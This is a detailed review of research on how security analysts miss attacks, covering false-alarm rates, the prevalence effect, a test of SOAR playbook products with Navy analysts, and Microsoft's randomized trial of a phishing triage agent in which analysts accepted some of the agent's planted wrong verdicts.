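In autumn 2019, William Roden and Lucas Layman had 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington triage simulated alerts to test how false alarms affect analysts. False alarms made up half the alerts for one group and 86% for the other. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports no significant effect on the share of attacks that people missed, but the experiment was too small to rule out a large effect. Other experiments, some with much rarer attacks, have found that people miss a larger share of attacks when attacks are rare. This could also affect people who check the alerts a machine has closed, because few of those alerts are likely to be attacks.

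### The task

The alerts in *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) all concerned impossible travel. Roden had worked as a security analyst at the university and modelled them on real alerts from its systems. Each alert gave two cities, the time between sign-ins, the number of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider at each end and the likelihood that the user was on a VPN. One true alarm showed sign-ins from Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart, both through ordinary telecom providers, with a VPN likelihood of 0%. One false alarm showed sign-ins from Miami and London 0.9 hours apart, but the Miami sign-in came through a mobile carrier because the user was in London with a phone that still connected through its home network.

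Participants played junior analysts who had to escalate or dismiss each alert. A playbook listed typical travel times between the cities and each city's level of concern (high for Moscow and Beijing, low for North American cities). It also included a warning that a few, many or all of the alerts might be false. Participants practised on five alerts with the answers available, then worked through 50 more at their own pace and could open the playbook at any time. They were not told how many of the 50 were real or whether their decisions were correct. Working analysts often get no feedback either, at least on the alerts they close.

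One group saw 25 true alarms and 25 false ones, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false. The researchers excluded one participant who failed an attention check, which left groups of 25 and 26.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mean sensitivity | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Median precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Median time on task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
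| Mean share of alerts judged correctly | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was not (p = 0.098). Chance alone would produce a sensitivity gap at least this large about one time in ten.

### Why seven attacks are too few

The median and the mean lead to opposite conclusions. The median participant in the 86% group missed one of the seven attacks, for a sensitivity of 0.86, but some missed far more, which lowered the mean. The lowest sensitivity was 0.29, or two attacks caught.

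With only seven true alarms, each miss lowers a participant's score by 14 percentage points. Someone who catches 80% of attacks in the long run would catch all seven about 21% of the time, and five or fewer about 42%. Averaging over 26 people removes much of this noise, but everyone saw the same seven attacks. If one of them was unusually hard, it lowered the whole group's score, and recruiting more participants would not have corrected for that.

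The means and standard deviations in the paper give a rough 95% interval for the effect of the extra false alarms on the miss rate. It runs from a 3-percentage-point decrease to a 21-point increase, which would take the rate from 22% to 43%. A SOC manager would want to know which end is closer to the truth, but the data from this experiment are not enough to determine that.

The result also depends on which alerts count as attacks. Roden's master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), appears to describe the same sessions, since both accounts give the same mean times for the two groups (13.95 and 19.25 minutes). But Roden counted only 2 true alarms in the second group instead of 7 and found the opposite result, with a mean sensitivity of 0.98 in the group with more false alarms and 0.84 in the other. Roden suggested that analysts who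 see many false alarms learn what normal activity looks like, so an attack stands out.

The researchers seem to have reclassified some alerts between the two analyses. Roden and Layman give totals of 30 true and 43 false alarms for the whole dataset, but their list of scenarios adds up to 25 and 48, as in the thesis. If the 2 original true alarms are among the 7, participants escalated those 2 almost every time and the other 5 only about 57% of the time. So the apparent effect of false alarms on misses depends on five alerts that the researchers seem to have classified inconsistently. A SOC has the same problem when it calculates a miss rate, because somebody has to decide which alerts were attacks.

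### Precision and time

Median precision fell from 0.80 to 0.33, which looks like a large change in behaviour. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* attributes the fall partly to caution, and quotes a participant in the 86% group who escalated doubtful alerts "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

The larger share of false alarms explains the fall in precision without any change in behaviour. On average, the 50% group caught 78% of attacks, and its overall score implies that it wrongly escalated about 28% of harmless alerts. If the same people had judged 7 attacks and 43 harmless alerts equally well, they would have escalated about 5.5 attacks and 12 harmless alerts, for a precision of 31%. The 86% group wrongly escalated a slightly smaller share of harmless alerts, about 23%, but made more false escalations in total because it had more harmless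 alerts to judge.

The 86% group took about 40% longer than the 50% group over the same number of alerts, perhaps because it saw too few attacks to learn quickly what they looked like. But some of the difference is probably due to the people who volunteered outside class, most of whom ended up in the 86% group. They averaged 23.6 minutes, against 16.7 for all participants. The published paper describes the assignment as random, but Roden reports mistakenly giving all 20 students from an information security class the login codes for the 50% group, and these students made up most of that group.

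The thesis classed only two participants as having cyber security experience, and both were in the 50% group, so the results can't be used to compare professionals across groups.

### When attacks are rarer

Even in the 86% group, one alert in seven was a real attack, a far higher share than a SOC sees in its incoming queue. Psychologists usually find that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which is called the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

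Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe the usual explanation in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*: people can still tell targets from other items about as well as before, but they demand more evidence before reporting one, so they raise fewer false alarms and miss more targets.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested this with attacks sent by email. Participants did simulated clerical work on 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell faster and faster as attacks became rarer. According to Roden, the thirty participants, in three groups, had all first recognised at least 80% of the attacks in a practice set. So the people in the 1% group knew what an attack looked like and still missed a larger share. Each of them received only three attacks, so this experiment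 also had few chances to measure a miss.

The Wilmington researchers suggest that extreme rarity explains why Sawyer and Hancock found an effect on detection and they did not. This is plausible, but an earlier experiment found an effect at a more moderate rate. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, asked 24 volunteers to watch a scrolling list of internet addresses for 40 minutes and press a key when an entry matched one already on the screen. Volunteers detected 83% of matches when 20% of updates contained one, and 72% when 5% did. Nearly all of the difference came from volunteers who saw 16 updates a minute, who detected 77% of matches at the higher rate and 56% at the lower. Those who saw 8 a minute detected 89% at both rates. With only six people in each combination of speed and rate, the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that time pressure makes rare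 attacks harder to catch, and the Wilmington participants had no time limit.

Rare attacks also give people less to learn from. For *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance* (2012), Dutt, Ahn and colleagues trained 38 people to spot threats among network events, over ten rounds of 25 events each. Each round contained 3 threats for one group and 13 for the other. A threat was any event that an outsider had started and that had raised an alert, but participants had to work out this rule from their scores. Both groups then took the same test, in which 8 of 25 events were threats. The group trained on frequent threats caught 81% of them, compared with 37% for the group trained on rare threats. The difference in false alarms was not significant.

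The participants' written explanations suggest a reason. People who had trained on rare threats often looked for the word "malicious" in the description, an unreliable clue, and paid little attention to whether there was an alert. They had seen only 30 threats in training, compared with 130 for the other group, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rarity from the effect of having fewer examples, though the two usually go together in a SOC.

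### Feedback and expertise

Feedback may be another reason why the Wilmington experiment found no clear effect. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked medical professionals and novices to pick out abnormal blood cells in images (*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*). When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal if they were told after each image whether they had been right. Without feedback there was little or no change. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, found the same pattern.

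People who get no feedback and do not know how common the targets are have little reason to raise their standard of evidence. This was true of the Wilmington participants, but working analysts know that real attacks are rare. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which telling people that targets were rare was enough to produce the effect without feedback, so a SOC can't rely on the absence of feedback to protect its reviewers from it.

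The professionals in the blood-cell experiment showed a smaller effect than the novices, but in the same direction. Other researchers have found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners, so security analysts are probably susceptible too. The Wilmington alerts are public, so a SOC could repeat the experiment with its own staff. However, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025), which lists the alerts among datasets on human behaviour in security, notes that the task is narrow. A better version would use more attacks, assign people at random and settle the classification of every alert beforehand.

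### How a filter changes the two piles

An automated filter changes how rare attacks are among the alerts people review afterwards. If 20 of 10,000 alerts come from real attacks, a filter that escalates 90% of attacks and closes 99% of harmless alerts will escalate 18 attacks and about 100 harmless alerts. It will close the other 2 attacks and about 9,880 harmless alerts. Attacks make up one in 500 alerts before filtering, but about one in 7 of the escalated alerts and one in 4,941 of the closed ones.

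If a filter has sensitivity *s* and closes a share *c* of harmless alerts, it multiplies the odds that an alert is an attack by *s*/(1 − *c*) in the escalated queue and by (1 − *s*)/*c* in the closed pile. In this example, the odds rise 90-fold in the queue and fall about tenfold in the pile. The table compares this filter with a weaker and a stronger one for the same 10,000 alerts.

| Attacks escalated | Harmless alerts closed | Prevalence in the queue | Prevalence in the closed pile |
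|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 7% (16 of 216) | 1 in 2,446 |
| 90% | 99% | 15% (18 of 118) | 1 in 4,941 |
| 95% | 99.5% | 28% (19 of 69) | 1 in 9,931 |

A better filter makes work easier for analysts who read the escalated alerts but harder for anyone who reviews the closed ones. It leaves fewer attacks among the closed alerts, as intended, but people are worst at finding attacks when they are rare.

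The middle filter's queue has almost the same mix of attacks and false alarms as the 86% group's alerts. The Wilmington experiment is therefore mildly reassuring about analysts who work on escalations, since the typical participant caught six of seven attacks. It is not reassuring about the closed pile, where attacks are roughly 700 times rarer. Sawyer and Hancock found that more attacks succeeded at a 1% attack rate, but even that rate is about 50 times the rate in the closed pile.

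Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation removes the others. This fits email well, because a filter blocks suspected attacks and the employee reads the rest. In a SOC, the closed alerts are the equivalent of the email that gets through. The paradox applies much less to an analyst who works on escalations, because the filter has picked out the alerts they read.

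A reviewer who read 200 of the middle filter's closed alerts every working day, at the same prevalence, would encounter a real attack about once every five weeks. If the reviewer also wrongly flagged 23% of harmless alerts, as the 86% group did, they would raise about 46 false alarms a day, or more than 1,100 for every attack in the alerts reviewed. A professional with more time and better data should do much better than students who spent about 20 seconds on each alert. But to keep to ten false alarms per attack, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about one harmless alert in 500. They would have to demand very strong evidence before flagging an alert, which is also what makes people miss rare targets.

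People reviewing the alerts that a real filter has closed could miss more attacks than the prevalence effect alone would suggest. The filter closed these attacks because it classified them as harmless, and they will often look harmless to a person who has the same evidence. In the experiments, no filter had already removed the obvious attacks.

Making attacks less rare for the reviewer might help. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets in the long stretches of rare ones that followed. A SOC could copy this by planting known attacks among the alerts and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they had caught, though reviewers would probably also raise more false alarms. In medicine, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having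 each image screened twice.

Reviewers could instead start with the closures the filter was least certain about. If the 500 least certain closures contained one of the 2 missed attacks, they would be looking for one attack in 500 alerts, the same rate as in the original queue. The SOC would still need a large random sample to estimate how many attacks the filter misses overall, because attacks the filter closed confidently would not be near the top of this list.

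## Six SOAR products tested with US Navy analysts

SOCs automated triage with playbooks for several years before they had language models. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tested six commercial SOAR products with 24 people, 21 of them from US Navy SOCs. *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges, Rice and colleagues, 2023) reports that four of the products clearly sped up investigations and that none slowed them down on average. But with every product, participants produced worse tickets (the records of their investigations) than when they followed a written procedure by hand.

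### What a playbook does with a malware alert

*IC-SECURE* (2023), a paper on software that helps analysts write playbooks, distinguishes investigative playbooks, which collect information about an alert, from response playbooks, which act on it. Palo Alto Networks combines the two in its playbook for malware. Suppose monitoring software on an employee's laptop raises an alert about a downloaded file. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Review the Malware Investigation Response Incident Handler Playbook*, the SOAR software then does roughly the following:

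1. It starts a timer for the SOC's response and assigns an analyst to the case.
2. It collects the details of the alert, along with any new alerts that belong to the same incident.
3. It looks up the file, internet addresses and other traces in databases of known threats.
4. It searches for related traces, examines the command that started the program, and checks the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspect files safely.
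5. Depending on the severity, it asks the analyst whether to go on to remediation (removing the threat) or close the incident as a false positive.

The playbook then pauses for the analyst's decision. If the analyst confirms an attack, the software can open a ticket for IT staff to wipe the laptop and reinstall its operating system. It can also tag files as malicious or benign for block and allow lists, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Malware Investigation and Response*. Mistakenly closing an alert could therefore make the next copy of the same malware harder to catch.

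The SOC's settings determine what the software can do without an analyst's approval. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XDR Malware*, the default settings let it fetch the file from the laptop and run it in a sandbox, but not cut the laptop off from the network. A SOC can also let the software handle duplicate incidents. It then scores how similar two incidents are, using details such as the user, file name and command, and normally only links the similar ones. If the SOC chooses "Close" instead, the software automatically closes any incident that scores above 0.9 out of 1. Palo Alto Networks warns that analysts may be unable to reopen some of these incidents.

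At step 5, the analyst can catch a miss if the evidence is on the screen. The standard screen for this playbook shows only one item of each kind, such as one file, even when the software has analysed several. An analyst who looks no further could clear a harmless file and overlook a malicious one from the same incident.

*IC-SECURE* notes that analysts write playbooks for a fixed set of alerts and have to update them when the SOC adds a security tool. A playbook may be useless against an alert its author did not foresee.

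### How Oak Ridge ran the test

The US Navy funded the study as a competition with a $750,000 prize. Eleven vendors submitted videos of their products, Navy staff rated the videos, and six products went on to the hands-on test. The rules required the researchers to keep the products anonymous.

The researchers built a network of about 50 virtual machines with the security software of a typical SOC. Its SIEM recorded about 100,000 events an hour. After talking to SOC staff about their routine work, they wrote a step-by-step procedure for each of these tasks:

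| Task | What the participant had to produce | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion alert (two per test) | A verdict on whether the alert was real and, if so, a list of affected machines | About an hour |
| Malware triage (two per test) | A verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious | About 15 minutes |
| Malware investigation | A final verdict on a suspicious file | Not stated |
| Report on an internet address | A formatted report based on recorded network traffic | At least an hour |

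A further task, sharing a report with another SOC, had no manual equivalent.

Participants had between five months and 21 years of experience, and 11 of the 24 described their job as security operator. The three from outside the Navy worked at Oak Ridge and helped run the study. In the baseline test, participants followed the written procedure without a SOAR product. In the other tests, they used a product that its vendor had set up for the same tasks. The vendor also provided the training and instructions.

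Every second, a script recorded which window was active, so the researchers could calculate how long each investigation took and how often the participant switched windows. They also graded the tickets for accuracy and completeness.

Most participants tried two or three products, and each product had at least eight users. This produced 68 tests, each of one person in one condition. Only six were baseline tests, so every comparison with manual work depends on those six.

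### Faster investigations and worse tickets

The largest time saving was in malware triage. Participants working by hand retrieved each quarantined file, submitted it to VirusTotal, classified it by the number of scanners that flagged it, and told the monitoring software what to do with it. If the file was suspicious, they also opened a ticket for a more senior analyst. A SOAR product could run all these steps almost instantly. A SOC with 40 such alerts a day would save about ten hours of work.

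Across all the tasks, four products reduced both investigation time and window switching, and the other two roughly matched the baseline. When analysts switch windows, they have to remember what one system showed while searching the next. Even in investigations with similar amounts of switching, participants worked faster with a SOAR product. Some of the gain could come from practice, since people who tested several products repeated similar tasks, but practice is unlikely to explain a 15-minute job becoming almost instant.

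Ticket scores were lower than the baseline for all six products, and Bridges and colleagues describe the manual tickets as "far better". They adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each task and rescaled them from 0 to 1, so a given drop doesn't correspond to a particular number of errors. The consistency across products is striking, but there were so few baseline tests that a handful of unusually careful participants could have made all six products look worse.

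Experience made little difference. The researchers found no strong relationship between years of experience and ticket completeness, with or without a SOAR product.

### Why the tickets got worse

The products filled in parts of the ticket automatically, but the same product might fill in a field during one investigation and leave it blank in the next. Bridges and colleagues suspect that participants trusted this automatic filling, which was less thorough than their own work. If they are right, many participants were complacent and didn't notice what was missing from a form that looked finished. An empty form would have made it clear that they had to fill in every field themselves.

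The other likely cause is hurried configuration. Each vendor had 13 working days to prepare, and only the last seven were in the test environment. Some products did not fill in the ticketing system's custom fields correctly. One participant thought many of the problems came from how the vendor had set up the product for the test, and that a SOC could fix them by tailoring the product. If so, the same products might produce good tickets after a few months in a real SOC.

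The data offer some evidence against this explanation. The researchers rated how well each vendor had configured its product, and on average the better-configured products did not produce more complete tickets. However, the ratings compared the products only with one another, and all the vendors worked to the same short deadline, so even the best-rated installation could have been poor. The overall rating also combined ticketing with data collection and playbook setup. On the network intrusion task, ticket scores were somewhat related to how well the vendor had set up the ticketing and the playbooks.

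Poor configuration can leave a field blank or wrong, and misplaced trust can then keep the analyst from correcting it. Better configuration would reduce faults, but analysts might then check even less, so each remaining fault could be more likely to be missed.

The grading may also have favoured the baseline. The rubric included extra information that vendors had said their own products' tickets should contain. If graders expected more fields in a SOAR ticket than in a manual one, that explains some of the drop in completeness.

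A follow-up experiment could separate these explanations by testing three versions of one product, with the ticket filled in correctly, left blank, or filled in with a few planted errors. All three groups would need the same rubric. If participants completed the blank tickets well but didn't correct the planted errors, misplaced trust would be the better explanation.

### Why a ticket score is not a miss rate

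A ticket score combines the verdict with the quality of the paperwork, so a ticket that misses malware can score higher than one that catches it. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten fields. An analyst who marks malware as benign but completes the other nine fields scores 90%, while an analyst who correctly escalates it but leaves out three details scores 70%.

Poor tickets can still let attackers through. Participants had to list every affected machine in the network intrusion task. If the list omits one, the next analyst may clean the others and leave the attacker a way back in. A SOC would want to know how many of the lost points came from omissions like this and how many from trivial ones.

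Even if verdicts had been counted separately, there would have been too few to compare miss rates. If the six baseline tests had included 12 real attacks and participants had caught all 12, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Attacks were also common in the test. At least one of the two files in each pair of malware triage tasks was suspicious or malicious, whereas a SOC might see one real attack in thousands of alerts. The researchers gave participants one file at a time and told them to investigate it, so the test could not show whether an analyst would have opened the alert without being told to. They acknowledge that real SOCs often have too many files to investigate this way.

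The choice of test files also limited the study. The malware procedure relied on the VirusTotal score, and the researchers chose files whose scores led to the intended verdicts, so anyone who followed the procedure correctly would get the right answer. In 3CX's case, the same kind of check gave the wrong answer twice. The test could not have shown that a product that automated the Oak Ridge procedure perfectly would have repeated 3CX's mistake.

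### Can a playbook lift a junior analyst?

Vendors and buyers hope that SOAR will let junior analysts work at the level of senior ones. Bridges and colleagues tried to test this but concluded that their method could not answer the question. They measured the quality of an investigation by its ticket, and automatic filling had made the tickets worse, which could have hidden differences between participants. Tickets from experienced participants were also no more complete than those from inexperienced ones, so by this measure there was no difference for the products to reduce.

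The written procedure may explain why there was no gap. When everyone has to look up a file and classify it by its score, a person with 20 years' experience has little chance to use it. Experience should matter more when the procedure does not fit the case, for instance when a file has a low score but behaves strangely. *SoK* (2026), a review of what influences incident response, reports that playbooks can help make up for a lack of experience, but that standard procedures can also keep analysts from acting beyond them.

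So a SOC could reasonably give a new analyst a playbook for routine alerts. But the Oak Ridge results give no reason to expect that the analyst will notice when the playbook is wrong, and an analyst who only confirms its output may not learn to spot its errors.

### When a playbook fails without warning

The researchers also tested each product without people. They cut the network's internet connection and started a malware investigation. The products responded in very different ways:

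- One completed its playbook and the ticket, with warnings about the queries that had failed.
- Two stalled and displayed an error message.
- One stalled without an error message.
- One, which ran in the cloud, could not start its playbook.
- One ran its playbook to the end and produced an incorrect result.

The last failure is the most dangerous for triage because an analyst has little reason to recheck a playbook that finished, whereas somebody may eventually notice a case left unfinished by one that stalled. Bridges and colleagues do not describe the incorrect result, but a failed lookup could produce one. For example, a playbook might close an alert if fewer than three VirusTotal scanners flag the file. If the lookup fails and the software records the missing answer as zero, the playbook will treat the file as clean and close the alert.

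In another test, the researchers cut off each product's network access while they introduced malware, then restored it. Five products recovered the events they had missed, and one of these also displayed a notice of the interruption. The sixth did not recover them. It would have given no verdict on an attack during the outage, and analysts using it would have had no alert to examine. The tests identified possible failures, but a few trials on six products are not enough to estimate how often those failures occur.

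This problem can also occur in a SOC with a working internet connection, because passwords for connected services expire and suppliers change their systems. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure script error handling in a playbook* describes a choice between stopping a playbook when a step fails and letting it continue. The company's *Playbook Task Field Reference* describes another option, which skips a branch if the automation it needs is unavailable. Stopping at every error could leave hundreds of alerts waiting because one minor service is down, but if the playbook continues, the verdict may rest on less evidence than the analyst assumes. A sensible compromise is to let the playbook continue but prevent it from closing the alert as harmless when an important lookup has failed.

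In Microsoft's Sentinel, a SIEM with built-in automation, the health log can record "Success" for a playbook that achieved nothing. Microsoft's *Monitor the health of your automation rules and playbooks* explains that the status means only that the playbook was triggered. To find out whether its steps worked, a SOC has to turn on a separate diagnostic log for each playbook. A manager who checks only the health log could see nothing but successes while a lookup has been failing for weeks.

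The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns of a similar problem with searches of security logs. A failed query often returns no report, which staff can mistake for a search that found nothing. The guidance recommends regular exercises with known attack techniques to confirm that the SIEM raises the right alerts and the SOAR software acts on them as intended. Given the Oak Ridge test, it would also be useful to repeat the exercise with one outside service switched off.

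This maintenance takes skilled people. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations that run these systems themselves to expect to need several full-time staff to configure and maintain them, and it considers SOAR unsuitable for most organisations without an experienced security team. This is a problem for a small SOC that hopes to use automation in place of staff it cannot hire.

### What analysts prefer

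Before the hands-on tests, Navy staff ranked automation as the feature they most wanted in a SOAR product. After using the products, several participants worried about too much automation. One wanted a "double check option" in case the automation made an error, and said that analysts needed to review tickets before closing them. The senior analysts favoured a product that would speed up routine steps and prompt the user when human attention was needed.

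Participants also tended slightly to prefer the products they did worse with. They strongly preferred Tool 5, but they produced poor tickets with it and worked at a mediocre speed. They worked fastest and switched windows least with Tool 2, but gave it middling ratings. Some praised its automation, while others thought it automated too much.

The correlation is weak, and Tool 5 may account for much of it. About 31% of the cells in the data table were empty, so the researchers estimated the missing values. Analysts' ratings were clearly a poor substitute for measuring performance, though the evidence is too weak to conclude that analysts choose bad tools. This raises a concern about the competition itself, because Navy staff had eliminated five of the 11 products based on videos, and nobody knows how analysts would have performed with those.

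Respondents to Tilbury and Flowerday's survey of 720 analysts preferred fully manual or fully automated work to sharing it with a machine, which seems to conflict with the senior analysts' views. But the survey asked how analysts would like tasks to be handled, whereas the Oak Ridge participants were commenting on products they had just used. The Navy staff became less enthusiastic about automation after trying it, so general preferences may not predict what analysts will want from a particular tool.

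The Oak Ridge tickets also suggest a good reason to dislike sharing work with software. When software fills in some fields on some days, the analyst is responsible for the whole ticket but cannot tell in advance which parts need attention. The analyst's job is clearer when everything is done by hand. Full automation also removes the confusion, but it removes the person who might have caught the error. It would be better if the software always filled in the same fields and marked any it could not complete.

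Job security could affect preferences as well. *SoK* describes analysts stuck with a high volume of repetitive alerts, where reducing that volume would have led management to cut analysts' jobs. People in that position have a reason to resist automation even if it works well. Tilbury and Flowerday advise SOCs to introduce automation gradually so that analysts will accept it. A gradual introduction also lets the SOC compare the machine's verdicts with those of analysts still doing the work by hand.

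### Error counts from working SOCs

Oak Ridge gave vendors a few days to configure products that a SOC would refine for months, so measurements from long-running deployments would be useful. Vendors can measure speed and volume most easily. Sophos (2026), which runs a monitoring service for other companies, reports that its AI closed 52% of cases without human intervention over twelve months. In cases the AI was authorised to resolve, the automated response took 89 seconds from when the case was created. A system that wrongly closed difficult cases would score just as well on both measures.

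*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) does report an error rate. AACT, which learns from analysts' decisions, reduced the alerts shown to analysts in a working SOC by 61% over six months, with a false negative rate of 1.36% over millions of alerts. It is not a SOAR playbook, but its results are more useful to a SOC manager than a ticket score or a response time.

If the 1.36% is the share of malicious alerts that AACT closed, a SOC with 1,000 such alerts would miss about 14 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many the analysts would have missed without AACT, and on whether other alerts from the same attacks got through. It also depends on who decided which alerts were malicious. If the analysts' verdicts were the standard, an attack that both they and AACT would dismiss does not count as a miss. To find those attacks, someone would have to reinvestigate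 a sample of the closed alerts without seeing the earlier verdicts.

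## Microsoft's trial of a phishing triage agent with 167 analysts

AACT's error rate depended on who decided which alerts were malicious. Researchers can avoid this problem by using cases that experts have already classified, and by planting errors in the machine's verdicts to see which analysts notice. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial of this kind. The agent judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Microsoft makes the agent, ran the trial and employs Bono, and now sells an extended version as the Security Alert Triage Agent.

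Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly labelled harmless, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the agent. Bono concludes that analysts should not review any alerts the agent labels harmless, but the trial's figures support this only if missed attacks do little harm or the agent misses very few attacks.

### Three groups and 25 emails

The trial began with a random sample of 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. Each participant received a queue of 25 emails, 5 of them attacks. For each email, they could open a folder with a screenshot, the message text, a list of links, pictures of the pages behind the links and a safe copy of any attachment. They then chose "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not change their answer.

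The 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft. About a quarter had less than a year's experience, and about a third had more than three years. Microsoft assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The verdict group (56 people) saw the agent's verdict on the screen for each email and could open a text file with its reasons. The emails that the agent had labelled malicious came first.
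- The order-only group (59 people) had its emails in the same order as the verdict group, but saw no verdicts and did not know that an agent had sorted them.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so the researchers added errors. In each queue they relabelled one harmless email as malicious and one attack as harmless. They gave the attack an explanation borrowed from a similar harmless email. For example, an attack that impersonated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. The verdict group saw five emails labelled malicious, one of them wrongly, followed by 20 labelled harmless, one of them also wrongly. This gave the agent a precision and recall of 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples.

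The researchers told the verdict group how accurate the agent was: "Malicious verdicts are 80% correct; Not Malicious verdicts are 95% correct." Both figures exactly matched the agent's accuracy on the queue, and few working analysts have such good information about their tools.

Participants earned four points for each attack they identified and one for each harmless email, because missed attacks do more harm than false alarms in practice. The researchers ranked everyone on points and on speed, then multiplied the two percentiles, so speed counted as much as accuracy. The top 10% received $85, the next 10% $70, the 10% after that $55, and everyone else who finished in good faith $35.

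### What the agent saved

Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. Nobody in the trial worked under the conditions this figure describes. The verdict group read all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated what would have happened if analysts had read only those the agent labelled malicious and the agent had closed the rest. The size of the gain depends on how accurate the agent is and how common attacks are:

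| | 12% of emails are attacks | 20% of emails are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent makes no errors | 6.5 times | 4.0 times |
| Agent has 80% precision and recall | 5.0 times | 3.1 times |

Skipping the emails labelled harmless accounts for about 83% of the 6.5-fold gain, and seeing the verdicts and explanations accounts for the other 17%. Only one email in 8.5 was an attack in the original sample, so an analyst who reads only attacks will find them much faster, even when spending longer on each.

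The formula in the trial's appendix measures confirmed attacks per minute spent on flagged emails and leaves out the agent's recall. An agent that flagged half as many attacks with the same precision would get the same score, because the analyst would finish in half the time.

The other headline figure is a 77% improvement in F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The control group scored 0.53, with a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 0.79. With an error-free agent and automatic closure, F1 rises to 0.93. But an error-free agent flags no harmless emails, so analysts who read only flagged emails cannot raise false alarms, which guarantees perfect precision. With the planted errors, F1 is 0.77, a 48% improvement over the control group.

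The figures for an agent with 80% precision and recall are a better guide to the product at the time. The agent caught all 11 attacks in the sample, but an agent with a true recall of 80% would do that about 9% of the time, and Microsoft had measured roughly 80% on much larger samples.

Bono also argues that the gain in speed does not reduce protection. At 80% agent recall, analysts under automatic closure would catch 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjustment for experience, the gap is 4 percentage points and not statistically significant. But the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about 16 points worse to 8 points better. Bono had suggested that a change in recall of up to 3 points either way would be acceptable, and the trial was too small to show that the loss stays within that margin.

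Microsoft's marketing omitted these conditions. Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, announced that the agent was generally available and listed "6.5X more malicious alerts" among the early results. That figure is a rate per minute of analyst time. No one could have found 6.5 times as many attacks in total, because the control group caught about four in five.

### When the agent was wrong

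Bono measured the agent's effect on judgement by comparing how the verdict and control groups handled the same types of email. The table gives the share of emails each group got wrong.

| Email and agent's verdict | Verdict group | Control group | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, labelled malicious | 12% | 18% | 0.37 |
| Harmless, labelled harmless | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, wrongly labelled malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.57 |
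| Attack, wrongly labelled harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The control group saw no labels, so its column shows how hard each type of email was for an analyst alone.

When the agent correctly labelled an email harmless, false alarms fell from 35% to 14%. When it wrongly labelled one harmless, many more people missed the attack. Each participant had one planted miss, so the 46% is 26 of 56 people and the 17% is 9 of 52. A rough 95% interval for the difference is 12 to 46 percentage points, so the effect is very unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain.

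Wrong malicious verdicts had no significant effect on errors, which Bono takes as evidence that analysts did not rubber-stamp them. But the interval runs from about 13 points fewer errors to 24 points more, so a substantial effect could have gone undetected. The timing data support Bono's reading better. The verdict group spent about 2.8 minutes on each attack, against 1.9 in the control group, and analysts who simply accepted the agent's verdicts would not have needed the extra time. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.)

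The verdict group also took time over the harmless emails, spending about 1.8 minutes on each. The control group spent 2.4 minutes, but the difference could be due to chance. Complacency may explain some of the misses, but many of these analysts probably looked at the evidence of an attack and still accepted the verdict, which is closer to automation bias.

The agent's ordering could also have contributed to the misses. In the verdict group's queue, the mislabelled attack was among 19 harmless emails that followed a run of obvious attacks. Because of the prevalence effect, some analysts might have missed it even without seeing a verdict. The order-only group was well suited to testing this, but Bono does not report its error rates by type of email. If that group also missed the attack around 40% of the time, the order would explain most of the misses, and hiding the verdicts would not help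 much.

The planted misses were attacks that the agent had originally caught, so they probably contained clearer signs of phishing than the attacks it really misses. Analysts working without the agent might miss far more than 17% of those real misses. The borrowed explanations were also generic, and an agent might give more persuasive reasons when it reaches a wrong verdict itself.

### A higher standard of evidence

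The harmless label may have made analysts worse at recognising attacks, or it may have made them demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, can separate these two effects. In this model, each email gives an analyst some degree of suspicion, and the analyst reports every email above a threshold they set. Attacks are more suspicious on average, but some harmless emails seem more suspicious than some attacks.

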